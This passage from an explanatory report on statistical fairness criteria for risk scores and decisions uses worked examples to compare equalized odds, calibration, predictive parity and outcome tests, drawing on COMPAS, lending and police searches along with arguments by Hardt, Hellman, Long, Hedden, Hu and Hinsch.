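| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |

The company rejects 80 of A's 530 qualified applicants (15%) and 120 of B's 390 (31%). Yet 25% of its hires from A fail, compared with 32.5% of those from B. Fewer of B's applicants have high scores, so more of its qualified applicants fall below the cut-off, and B's hires tend to score closer to it.

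The two metrics usually point in opposite directions when base rates are unequal, prediction is imperfect and both groups face a similar cut-off, though this depends on how the scores are spread. A strong enough double standard removes the disagreement. If the company hired people from B only when they scored 0.9, it would reject 300 of B's 390 qualified applicants (77%), and only 10% of its hires from B would fail. The company would then be harder on B by both metrics.

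COMPAS shows a mild version of the reversal. Black defendants fare much worse by the false positive rate, but white defendants fare slightly worse by the false discovery rate. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, compared with 37% of Black defendants.

### How close can decisions come to satisfying both?

Few auditors would insist on exactly equal rates, so the practical question is how large the remaining gaps must be. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They don't give a simple estimate of how large a gap to expect.

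Matsui Smola and Smola provide one. Take a score that is calibrated within groups, and call the difference between the average scores of people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 in one group its spread. A perfect score has a spread of 1 and a useless one has a spread of 0. Their equation then gives

weighted average of the two balance gaps = base-rate gap × (1 − spread)

The two balance gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores, one among people with Y = 1 and one among people with Y = 0. The average gap weights each by the share of such people in the other group. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, about that of COMPAS, the average gap is 9.6 points if the spread is 0.2 and 4.8 points if it is 0.6. At least one of the two balance gaps must be as large as this average. Better prediction and closer base rates both reduce the average, but with a moderately accurate score and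 base rates 12 points apart, the two balance gaps cannot both be near zero.

The most optimistic work, *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023), concerns decisions. It uses a computer to list the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are arithmetically possible for each pair of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. Only 3,640 combinations satisfied exact equality, all of them with equal base rates. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points in each metric raised the number to 199,314. With gaps of up to 5 points, many combinations were still possible when the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

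They also found more room when base rates were near 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% left more possibilities than 10% and 20%, although both pairs are 10 points apart. This is because the identity depends on the odds, which grow by a factor of 1.5 from 40% to 50% and by a factor of 2.25 from 10% to 20%.

A possible combination is not necessarily an attractive one. With the COMPAS base rates, a tool could keep all three gaps to about 5 points as follows:

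| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 59% |

This tool makes both kinds of mistake more often for Black defendants. Its predictive values are similar across groups partly because it predicts less well for the group with the higher base rate.

A tool could also stay within the tolerance by labeling very few people higher risk. Suppose it gave that label to 19% of Black reoffenders and 14% of white reoffenders, with false positive rates of 11% and 6%. The predictive values would be about 65% and 60%. All the gaps are again 5 points or less. But a Black defendant who would not reoffend is still nearly twice as likely as a white one to get the label, which is the disparity ProPublica reported. A tolerance in percentage points is lenient when the rates are low, so an auditor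 who allows one should also check the ratio between the groups' rates.

Bell and colleagues also tested real data, using 32 combinations of an outcome and a group characteristic from five datasets. For each combination, an optimization program searched for a list of people to select that kept the gaps in all three metrics small, with mistakes making up at least 30% of the list. It found such a list for at least one list length in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three failures was an outcome in a Ukrainian exam with base rates of 4% for female students and 11% for male students. The program succeeded for an outcome about travel time, for which the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%. In a diabetes dataset, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, suitable lists existed only when the program selected between 5% and 10% of patients. A tolerance in percentage points is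 most lenient when so few people are selected.

The program used everyone's actual outcome, which a court or bank cannot know when it makes a decision. Its lists prove that suitable selections exist, but not that a decision-maker could find them in advance. Bell and colleagues leave open how to do so.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy sufficiency exactly and bring the error rates as close to equality as that allows. These decisions are often nearly as accurate as those that minimize prediction loss. However, a small loss of accuracy does not imply a small gap in error rates, so an auditor would still have to measure the remaining gap.

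## Should people with the same outcome face the same chances?

When base rates differ between groups, auditors usually have to give up either equality among people who share an outcome or equality among people who share a decision. The argument for keeping the first is that two people who would both repay a loan are alike in the respect that matters most to the bank, so it seems wrong for one of them to have a better chance of getting the loan because of their group.

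Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this idea into a metric, equalized odds, to replace statistical parity. A lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving good borrowers in one group and an equal share of the other group at random. Statistical parity also forbids perfect prediction when base rates differ, because a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve a different share of each group. Equalized odds allows perfect prediction but rules out selecting good borrowers in one group while approving the other at random.

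Hardt and colleagues also proposed the weaker *equal opportunity* for cases where Y = 1 is the outcome that earns a benefit, such as repaying a loan. It requires only equal true positive rates, so it doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

Their most distinctive argument is about who should lose out when predictions are uncertain. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 82% chance of repaying. Its applicants are 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 recent immigrants, and 700 people in each group would repay. Credit records divide the residents into 600 with a 90% chance of repaying and 400 with a 40% chance. The lender approves the 600, who include 540 of the 700 residents who would repay (77%). The immigrants have no credit records, so the lender gives each of them a 70% chance and refuses them all.

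A resident who would repay has a 77% chance of getting a loan and an immigrant who would repay has none, even though these scores are calibrated, the cut-off is the same for everyone, and the base rates are equal. Equal opportunity shows this gap. Comparing the refused applicants would show it too, since 40% of the refused residents and 70% of the refused immigrants would have repaid. To satisfy equal opportunity with its current data, the lender would have to approve many immigrants at a loss, which gives it a reason to find better data. Hardt and colleagues point out that the lender, unlike the applicants, can invest in better prediction.

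### Belief and action

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a different defense of comparing people who share an outcome. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them.

In one of her examples, a pediatrician recommends rabies shots for a baby after the family finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. With that same belief, the juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

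Hellman concludes that unequal accuracy does not show unfairness until we know which mistakes it produces. If an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, it matters whether the exam gives men higher or lower grades than they deserve.

Belief and action are not as separate as this suggests. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a COMPAS score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. White defendants with that score have a 20% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 40% for Black defendants. The judge's false belief about the score leads to harsher treatment of Black defendants. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for action, so her argument is best read as showing that predictive parity is not enough for fairness,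 rather than that it is irrelevant.

Her own proposal, *error ratio parity*, compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. She argues that this ratio matters because it can reflect how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. Airport security searches many harmless travelers because missing a terrorist would be much worse than an unnecessary search. Criminal courts weigh the mistakes the other way, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries applied this maxim only to white defendants, they would clearly be discriminating by race. With COMPAS, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but about half the false negative rate for white defendants, which looks like the same kind of double standard.

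Error ratio parity is a weaker condition than equalized odds. A test with both error rates at 40% in one group and both at 10% in another satisfies error ratio parity, even though it is four times as likely to misclassify people in the first group.

Hellman defines the ratio with rates, but Blackstone's maxim counts people, and the two can give different results. The court in the first example of this report has equal error rates, so it satisfies error ratio parity as Hellman defines it. But in group A it mistakenly detains as many people as it mistakenly releases, while in group B it mistakenly detains four times as many as it mistakenly releases (160 and 40). By Blackstone's way of counting, the court looks four times as willing to jail harmless people in B as in A.

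### Suspicion without proof

Hellman does not claim that an unequal error ratio is itself unfair, because the ratio depends on who comes before a court as well as on how the court treats them. She imagines police who arrest the first 100 people they meet on the street. A court that demanded the usual evidence would release nearly all of them. Its error ratio would be very different from that of a court whose police arrested only strong suspects, even if both courts gave the two kinds of mistake the same relative weight.

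Hellman still thinks a gap gives two reasons for suspicion when the worse-off group has suffered discrimination. First, the data may be wrong. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same offenses, arrest records exaggerate the difference in offending. Second, even accurate data may reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A court that relies on this fact treats them worse now because the state failed them before. She calls this "compounding injustice".

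These are good reasons to investigate, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much injustice contributed to it. Biased arrest data can distort the measured error rates, and unjust schooling can raise a group's risk without obviously changing the ratio.

The law professor Aziz Huq argues that we should ask whether a risk tool does more good than harm to a minority group as a whole, including its potential crime victims, because victims are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men bad grades. This helps unprepared men who never took the exam, because they face less competition for jobs. Her example shows that the benefit to these men does not cancel the unfairness to the men who were misgraded. It does not show that a legislature should ignore such benefits when deciding whether to use a risk tool, and Hellman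 accepts that they matter morally.

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) also tie fairness to how a decision-maker weighs mistakes. They argue that fairness depends on the decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, rather than on the results for those groups. Decision-makers choose a cut-off based on how they weigh each kind of error, so unequal concern leads to different cut-offs for different groups.

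On this view, an unequal error ratio is evidence of unequal care only if it reveals a difference in cut-offs. Often it does not.

### One cut-off, two error rates

If correct decisions cost nothing, the best cut-off for a decision-maker who wants to minimize the expected cost of mistakes is

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Long gives a more general version that also allows for the value of correct decisions. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a cut-off of 10/11, so a jury should convict when it is at least 91% sure. Among defendants exactly at this cut-off, there are ten guilty people for each innocent one. But error rates depend on everyone, including people far from the cut-off, and groups can differ in how many such people they have.

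Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. Suppose a court has accurate risk estimates and detains everyone with at least a 50% risk of rearrest. Group A has 1,200 defendants and group B has 1,000, and each person's risk is either 60% or 20%.

| Risk | A: people | A: would be rearrested | A: would not | B: people | B: would be rearrested | B: would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (detained) | 600 | 360 | 240 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
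| 20% (released) | 600 | 120 | 480 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 1,200 | 480 | 720 | 1,000 | 280 | 720 |

The false positive rate is 33% in A (240 of 720) and 11% in B (80 of 720). The false negative rate is 25% in A (120 of 480) and 57% in B (160 of 280). The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, but the rates differ because half of A's defendants are at high risk, compared with a fifth of B's. An auditor who saw only these rates might wrongly conclude that the court cares less about jailing harmless people in A.

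The court could equalize the false positive rates only by treating people with the same risk differently. It could bring A's rate down to 11% by releasing 400 of A's 600 high-risk defendants while still detaining all the high-risk defendants in B. Or it could bring B's rate up to 33% by detaining 200 of B's low-risk defendants, 160 of them harmless.

The police could also close the gap without the court changing any decisions. Suppose they arrested another 1,440 people from group A, none of whom would be rearrested, and the court released them all. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 11% (240 of 2,160), the same as group B's. The 240 people whom the court wrongly detained would still be in jail, and 1,440 others would have gone through a pointless arrest. Comparing false positive rates is therefore safe only when an auditor has also checked how people entered the pool.

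### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long uses cases like this to argue that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his main example, a teacher gives papers in two class sections either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are mistakes.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
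|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Mistaken Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there would have had the same 20% chance of being a mistake. Long argues that nobody can complain of unfairness between the groups unless someone has a reason to prefer the other group.

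The argument depends on what stays the same when we imagine Filbert in the other section. If his paper and the teacher's reading of it stay the same, so does his grade, and he has no reason to switch. If we know only that he deserved an A, switching cuts his chance of a mistaken B from 40% to 10%, so he has an obvious reason to do it. Similarly, in the court example, a defendant in A who takes their 60% risk estimate with them to B still goes to jail, but one who knows only that they would not be rearrested would much rather be in B. Patty and Penn's theorem about envy, which supports equalized odds, uses the second kind of comparison, where only the outcome is held fixed.

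The grading example also has a problem. A teacher who ignored the sections, and found good papers equally easy to recognize in both, would give a B to about the same share of the papers that deserve an A in each section. Suppose that share is 10%, and that 80% of the papers that deserve a B get one. Section 1 then has 8 correct Bs and 2 mistaken ones, as in Long's example, but section 2 has 16 correct Bs and only 1 mistaken one. The error rates are equal, but 80% of the Bs are correct in section 1 and 94% in section 2. Filbert's section could reach a 40% error rate only if its A papers were harder to recognize or the teacher graded it differently, and different grading would be a legitimate reason to complain.

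Applying the same rule to everyone can produce equal error rates in one setting and equal predictive values in another. Hardt and colleagues describe two cases that show why. In one, the evidence is something like a driving record, which differs between groups only because the outcome does. A score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds. A lender or insurer could predict better by also using group membership, or a stand-in such as the language a person speaks at home, but this looks like profiling. In the other case, the outcome depends directly on something like wealth, which differs between groups. The best score uses wealth alone, yet it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the metric, a lender would have to adjust the score by group.

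Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the best score has the same statistical relationship to outcome and group in both cases. No audit that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can therefore distinguish the two cases, even with decision-conditioned metrics. They conclude that a violation of equalized odds is a reason to investigate further, not proof of unfairness. Hellman takes much the same view of her ratio. Long also accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of underlying unfairness, so the three disagree less about audits than their conclusions suggest.

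### Recommendations that seem wrong

Long's other main objection is that equal false positive rates would sometimes require absurd changes. Imagine that officials give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, so to equalize the rates, officials would have to require a higher risk score from Black defendants. They would then help some white defendants while refusing Black defendants with the same risk.

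When the decision is a benefit, one could equalize the false negative rate, since it covers people who need the money and don't get it. But equalizing it in COMPAS would also favor white defendants, because their false negative rate is higher. Hellman offers a better reply, that a gap is suspicious mainly when it harms a group that has suffered discrimination, and this gap does not. Her reply, however, treats unequal error rates as a warning sign for particular groups and gives up equal error rates as a general requirement of fairness.

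Long also tries to explain why equal rates seem appealing. Suppose a trip organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are all suitable for a caving trip but has to leave 30 behind. A fair lottery would give each person a 20% chance of exclusion, so the men and women would face equal rates. (Long's text mistakenly gives 25%.) Long thinks people carry the intuition that equal rates are fair over to cases where nobody knows who is suitable and equal rates mean treating equally risky people differently.

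This diagnosis is plausible for forecasts of rearrest. It is less convincing for criminal trials, where the jury doesn't know who is innocent either. Many people would still object if innocent Black defendants were more likely to be convicted than innocent white ones, and Hellman cites an argument by Di Bello and O'Neil that equal protection requires everyone to face the same risk of mistaken conviction. The difference may be that defendants at trial usually know whether they are guilty, while those at a bail hearing usually don't know whether they will be rearrested.

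### How post-processing equalizes the rates

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to enforce their metrics on a finished score. Their method is called *post-processing* because it leaves the prediction model alone and changes only how the decision-maker turns scores into decisions. It needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes.

The decision-maker first calculates the false positive and true positive rates that each possible cut-off would produce in each group. Plotting these pairs gives each group's *ROC curve*. To satisfy equal opportunity, the decision-maker only has to choose a cut-off for each group that gives the same true positive rate. If the score is finely graded, this requires no lottery.

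Equalized odds is harder because both rates have to match. Two groups' curves may cross only at a bad combination of rates, or only at the useless extremes of accepting everyone or no one. The decision-maker can solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs for a group, which can produce any combination of rates on the straight line between those cut-offs' points on the curve. The decision-maker then picks the combination with the lowest expected loss that every group can reach.

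In the court example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best shared combination is a false positive rate of 22% and a true positive rate of 50%. To reach it, the court detains two-thirds of A's high-risk defendants, chosen by lottery. In B, it detains all the high-risk defendants and one in eight of the low-risk ones, again chosen by lottery.

| | A: one cut-off | A: equalized odds | B: one cut-off | B: equalized odds |
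|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Detained needlessly | 240 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Released, would be rearrested | 120 | 240 | 160 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 47% |

The total stays at 320 needless detentions, but A has 80 fewer and B has 80 more. The court also releases 100 more people who would be rearrested.

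### Who pays?

Hardt and colleagues say that their approach moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. This is partly true when the decision-maker is a lender. They tested the approach on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a loan is profitable when the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
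|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender much less than equalized odds because the lender can still use the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers. Under equalized odds, the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every racial group who would not default.

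In the court example, the harm falls on the additional detainees in B and anyone harmed by the additional people released, not on the decision-maker. The incentive argument therefore works much better for a company that loses money on its mistakes than for a public body that does not.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, examine the moral cost of both devices. Their main concern about group-specific cut-offs is that such cut-offs hold people to different standards because of their group. But they give an example where different cut-offs would restore a common standard. If biased managers had lowered every woman's appraisal score by about the same amount, a lower cut-off for women would undo the bias. The example is persuasive, but it depends on knowing the size of the bias, which a gap in error rates does not reveal.

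People also expect an official to give reasons for a serious decision and to decide identical cases alike. A lottery meets neither expectation and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Hardt and colleagues limit the lottery to people whose scores fall between two cut-offs, but Weerts and colleagues point out that the cut-offs can be any distance apart. The lottery can therefore decide much more than close calls. In the court example, it decides the cases of all 600 high-risk defendants in A and all 800 low-risk defendants in B, or 1,400 of 2,200 people.

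They also raise the "levelling down" objection, a standard complaint against valuing equality for its own sake. Post-processing cannot make a score more informative about the group it predicts worst. If a medical test works better for men than for women, a clinic can equalize the error rates by making worse decisions about men, but this doesn't help any women. The objection is weaker when places are limited. If a company can interview only 20 people, wrongly rejecting a man leaves a place for someone else, who may be a woman.

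Some writers would accept these drawbacks in certain cases. Weerts and colleagues think a lender could justify a more lenient cut-off for women if past injustice caused their higher default rate. (They cite Long in support of a similar view about pretrial risk scores, but Long's 2020 preprint argues the opposite.) *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* tentatively argues that adjustments to equalize error rates should sometimes be allowed even if they break calibration. But Hardt and colleagues' method chooses the most accurate decisions with equal error rates, so it cannot set the adjustment in proportion to the injustice. The cut-off that equalizes the rates could compensate women too little or too much.

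Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better data and features are no longer an option. Hellman rejects separate cut-offs by race, which she considers unconstitutional when an American court uses them. But she would allow race to determine which other facts a model relies on. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A model that took race into account could stop counting unstable housing against Black defendants while applying the same cut-off to everyone. This would reduce mistakes rather than shift them between groups, although some gap in error rates would probably remain while the groups' risks differed.

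## Should the same decision mean the same thing for every group?

The argument for comparing people who share a decision is that the decision should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. In the first court example, detention is weaker evidence against people from group B than against people from group A. An employer who treats all former detainees alike will therefore penalize harmless people from group B disproportionately. The same concern applies to judges who read risk scores.

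In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups, the version for scores, mostly by arguing against rival criteria.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden looks for an indisputably fair predictor and checks which metrics it violates. If such a predictor can violate a metric, fairness does not require satisfying that metric.

In his example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses each coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

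Suppose room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The rooms still differ on all ten of the other criteria that Hedden considers:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
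| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

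Room B does worse because its coins' chances of landing heads are close to 50%, and nobody is to blame for that. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is a requirement of fairness. Calibration holds because the share of people who get heads matches the score at each level. For example, 9 of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, as do 6 of the 10 with a score of 0.6.

Predictive parity is among the criteria that fail, so the example supports decision-conditioned metrics only when they are applied to scores, and counts against applying them to decisions.

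The example could not have ruled out calibration, because a predictor that reports everyone's true chance is calibrated in any group. The case for calibration is the argument about evidence, and Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness.

In a harder variant of the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. A predictor that ignores the rooms might give everyone 0.2, which is too high for A and too low for B. It can be calibrated for both rooms only if it uses room membership. Hedden would rather allow that than give up calibration, but many people would hesitate if the groups were races instead of rooms. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the calibration requirement altogether. It argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary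 hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should be judged the same way.

The example is also little help in judging how suspicious an auditor should be of a gap. If thousands of people went into two rooms at random, the two groups would be nearly identical, so a 15-point gap in predictive values would suggest that something other than chance had sorted them. Hedden accepts that a violated metric can be evidence of unfairness. He also notes that race and gender, unlike rooms, influence people's features and have been the basis of oppression.

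### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a risk score is a different kind of number from the label on a coin. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows its bias, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS used data about other defendants. Most predictions about people also rely on data about other people.

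Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. A car insurer could base a customer's premium on the customer's own accident record, or on the accidents of other drivers of the same age and sex. The second method makes careful drivers pay for how other people drive. The claim isn't absolute, since an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if that improves the chance of saving the current one. But predictions from other people's data still need a justification, usually that they do more good than harm overall. They suggest that this justification may be enough only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that a metric such as equalized odds could define "proportionate".

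On this view, Hedden's coins show only that the ten criteria are unnecessary for a rare kind of prediction. Viganò and colleagues compare this to discovering that one kind of whale can be healthy without being blue, which proves nothing about another kind. The logic is sound, but it leaves open whether equalized odds is necessary for most real predictions.

Another of Hedden's cases is harder to answer for those who think fairness requires equal error rates. He imagines a calibrated score for something like loan default, based on any features, and then splits the people at random into two rooms. The score could come entirely from other people's data. Error rates might still differ between the rooms, but nobody would say the score was unfair to people because of their room. If fairness requires equal error rates between Black and white borrowers but not between rooms, the reason must be something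 about race, such as its history. It can't be where the data came from, because that is the same in both cases.

### One score, many groups

A coin's label settles what to believe about that coin. The philosopher Lily Hu denies that calibration can do the same for a person's score. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), she points out that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome, to people in eight groups of equal size. The share of each group that has the outcome is:

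| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because 92.5% of the men have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her 8 means 80% if we use her race or her age, 67.5% if we use her sex, and 70% if we use all three. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

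Checking calibration in more groups helps, but it can't solve the problem completely. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because we can always put the people an imperfect predictor got wrong into a group of their own. And if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would no longer need calibration to reassure us.

Hu considers two replies. The first is that calibration guarantees something only about groups, such as that men's and women's scores are equally reliable on average. She thinks this is little comfort to Emily. The second, which would be Hedden's own, is that miscalibration is unfair to people because of their group membership. But a judge who acts only on the score does not treat Emily as a white person, as a woman or as a 20-year-old, and we can't tell from statistics alone which of these memberships, if any, explains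 the error in her score.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, but checking calibration can still reveal specific mistakes. If an auditor finds that an 8 means 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women, the developer can correct that mistake even if Emily's score remains wrong in other ways. Hu allows that her argument may not persuade people who use calibration to look for other kinds of unfairness. Her argument is also not a reason to prefer equal error rates, since she thinks the same problem affects every attempt to infer fairness for individuals from a group statistic.

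### Equal predictive values as the only test

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2026) defends the metric that Hedden's coin example counts against. He argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its positive and negative predictive values are equal across groups, and that no other formal test is needed. This test amounts to sufficiency, although he concentrates on false positives. One of his worries is that if both kinds of metric were valid, a company could go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever suited its business. In 2023 he favored comparing people who share an outcome, but he now considers that view a mistake.

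His main argument is about how to estimate someone's risk of being a false positive. The false positive rate gives this risk only for people with Y = 0, and if we knew who they were, we wouldn't need a prediction. If we know only a defendant's group, the risk in the first court example is 10% in A and 16% in B. But once the court has detained someone, we know that too, and under Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, an estimate should use everything we know. We should therefore look only at detainees, for whom the risk is 20% in A and 50% in B.

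Hinsch discusses an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the false positive rate is the right figure. But Hinsch argues that the security staff don't know this, and that nobody could defend a general rule against acting on reasonable expectations about people whenever those people know better. He adds that such cases are unusual. Loan applicants, for example, are often no better than the bank at predicting whether they will repay.

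The principle of total evidence, which Hinsch uses to support predictive values, favors individual risk scores over them. A court that uses a risk score knows more about a detainee than the fact of their detention. If the detainee has a calibrated score of 0.9, and the court knows nothing else, the chance that the detention is needless is 10%, whatever the group's average. The principle also favors any further evidence about the person over the score, and by Hu's argument there is no obvious place to stop.

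Hinsch's other argument is that a gap in error rates is not enough to show discrimination, because equal predictive values make error rates differ when base rates differ. This is correct, but he also claims that predictive values can show whether a model is biased. The coins are a counterexample, because the predictor is unbiased and yet 40% of its predictions of heads are wrong in room B, compared with 25% in room A. Hinsch would tolerate small differences, but not one as large as these 15 points.

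His test works better in his example of recruitment. He cites evidence that assessments of cognitive ability often predict job performance less well for women than for men, and he attributes this to a shortage of data about professionally successful women. Here the unequal predictive values are a sign of a fault that better data could fix.

Hinsch treats the effects of unequal error rates on groups as a matter of distributive justice rather than discrimination. Distributive justice has two requirements. First, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, including for those whom a bad score hurts most. A low credit rating for moving house often, for instance, may harm a poor person far more than a well-paid professional. Second, the overall results must fit a just distribution across society. A promotion tool could have equal predictive values for men and women and still screen out so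 many capable women that senior management stays mostly male. Hinsch thinks this can be unjust, partly because senior managers make decisions that affect everyone. But a regulator who adopted his framework could not call the tool discriminatory and would need another basis for intervening.

### The outcome test

Economists were comparing success rates to detect discrimination long before the debate about algorithms. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, trace the method to Gary Becker's work from 1957 onward. A *benchmark test* of a lender compares how often white and minority applicants get loans, but the applicants may differ in creditworthiness, and researchers rarely see everything the lender saw. Becker's *outcome test* instead compares repayment rates among the loans the lender made. If minority borrowers repay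 more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have held minority applicants to a higher standard.

When the decision is a burden, the inference is reversed. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion. The share of searches that find something, called the hit rate, is the positive predictive value, with D = 1 for a search and Y = 1 for a driver who has contraband. Comparing hit rates is much more practical than comparing false positive rates, because police know what they found in the cars they searched, but nobody knows how many of the other drivers had contraband.

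The outcome test can suggest a double standard where none exists, because a hit rate averages over everyone above the search threshold and so can differ between groups that face the same threshold. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects error rates. Simoiu and colleagues imagine that some drivers in each group have a 1% chance of carrying contraband, while the rest have a 75% chance if they are white and a 50% chance if they are Black. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance. If 100 drivers in each group are above that threshold, the searches find contraband on 75 white drivers and 50 Black drivers. Under the outcome test, this difference would count as evidence of bias against Black drivers, even though officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

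The test can even identify the wrong group as the victims of bias. In another of their examples, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. One explanation is that officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% but blue drivers only when it is at least 35%, which is biased against red drivers. But thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers could produce the same four figures if the blue drivers' risks are more spread out. Officers would then be biased against blue drivers, even though they search them less often and find contraband in a larger share of those searches.

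Risks can be distributed differently across groups for ordinary reasons. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent minority drivers may look nervous because they expect discrimination, which makes it harder for officers to tell them from guilty drivers.

The *threshold test* gets around the problem by estimating the bars directly. It assumes that an officer judges how likely a stopped driver is to have contraband, searches if that chance is above a fixed bar, and finds contraband with exactly that chance. Each combination of race and police department has three unknowns: the bar, the drivers' average risk, and how much their risks vary. The data provide only two figures for each combination, the search rate and the hit rate, which is why the figures for the red and blue drivers can be explained in two ways.

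The model therefore assumes that the average and the variation each combine an effect for race and an effect for department. With 100 departments and four racial groups, for example, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 figures in the data.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. They found that infra-marginality occurs in practice and can make the outcome test misleading. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) then applied the threshold test to stops across the United States, tens of millions of them according to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017).

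The accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumptions about how risks vary. The test also starts with drivers whom the police have already stopped, so it can't detect bias in the stops.

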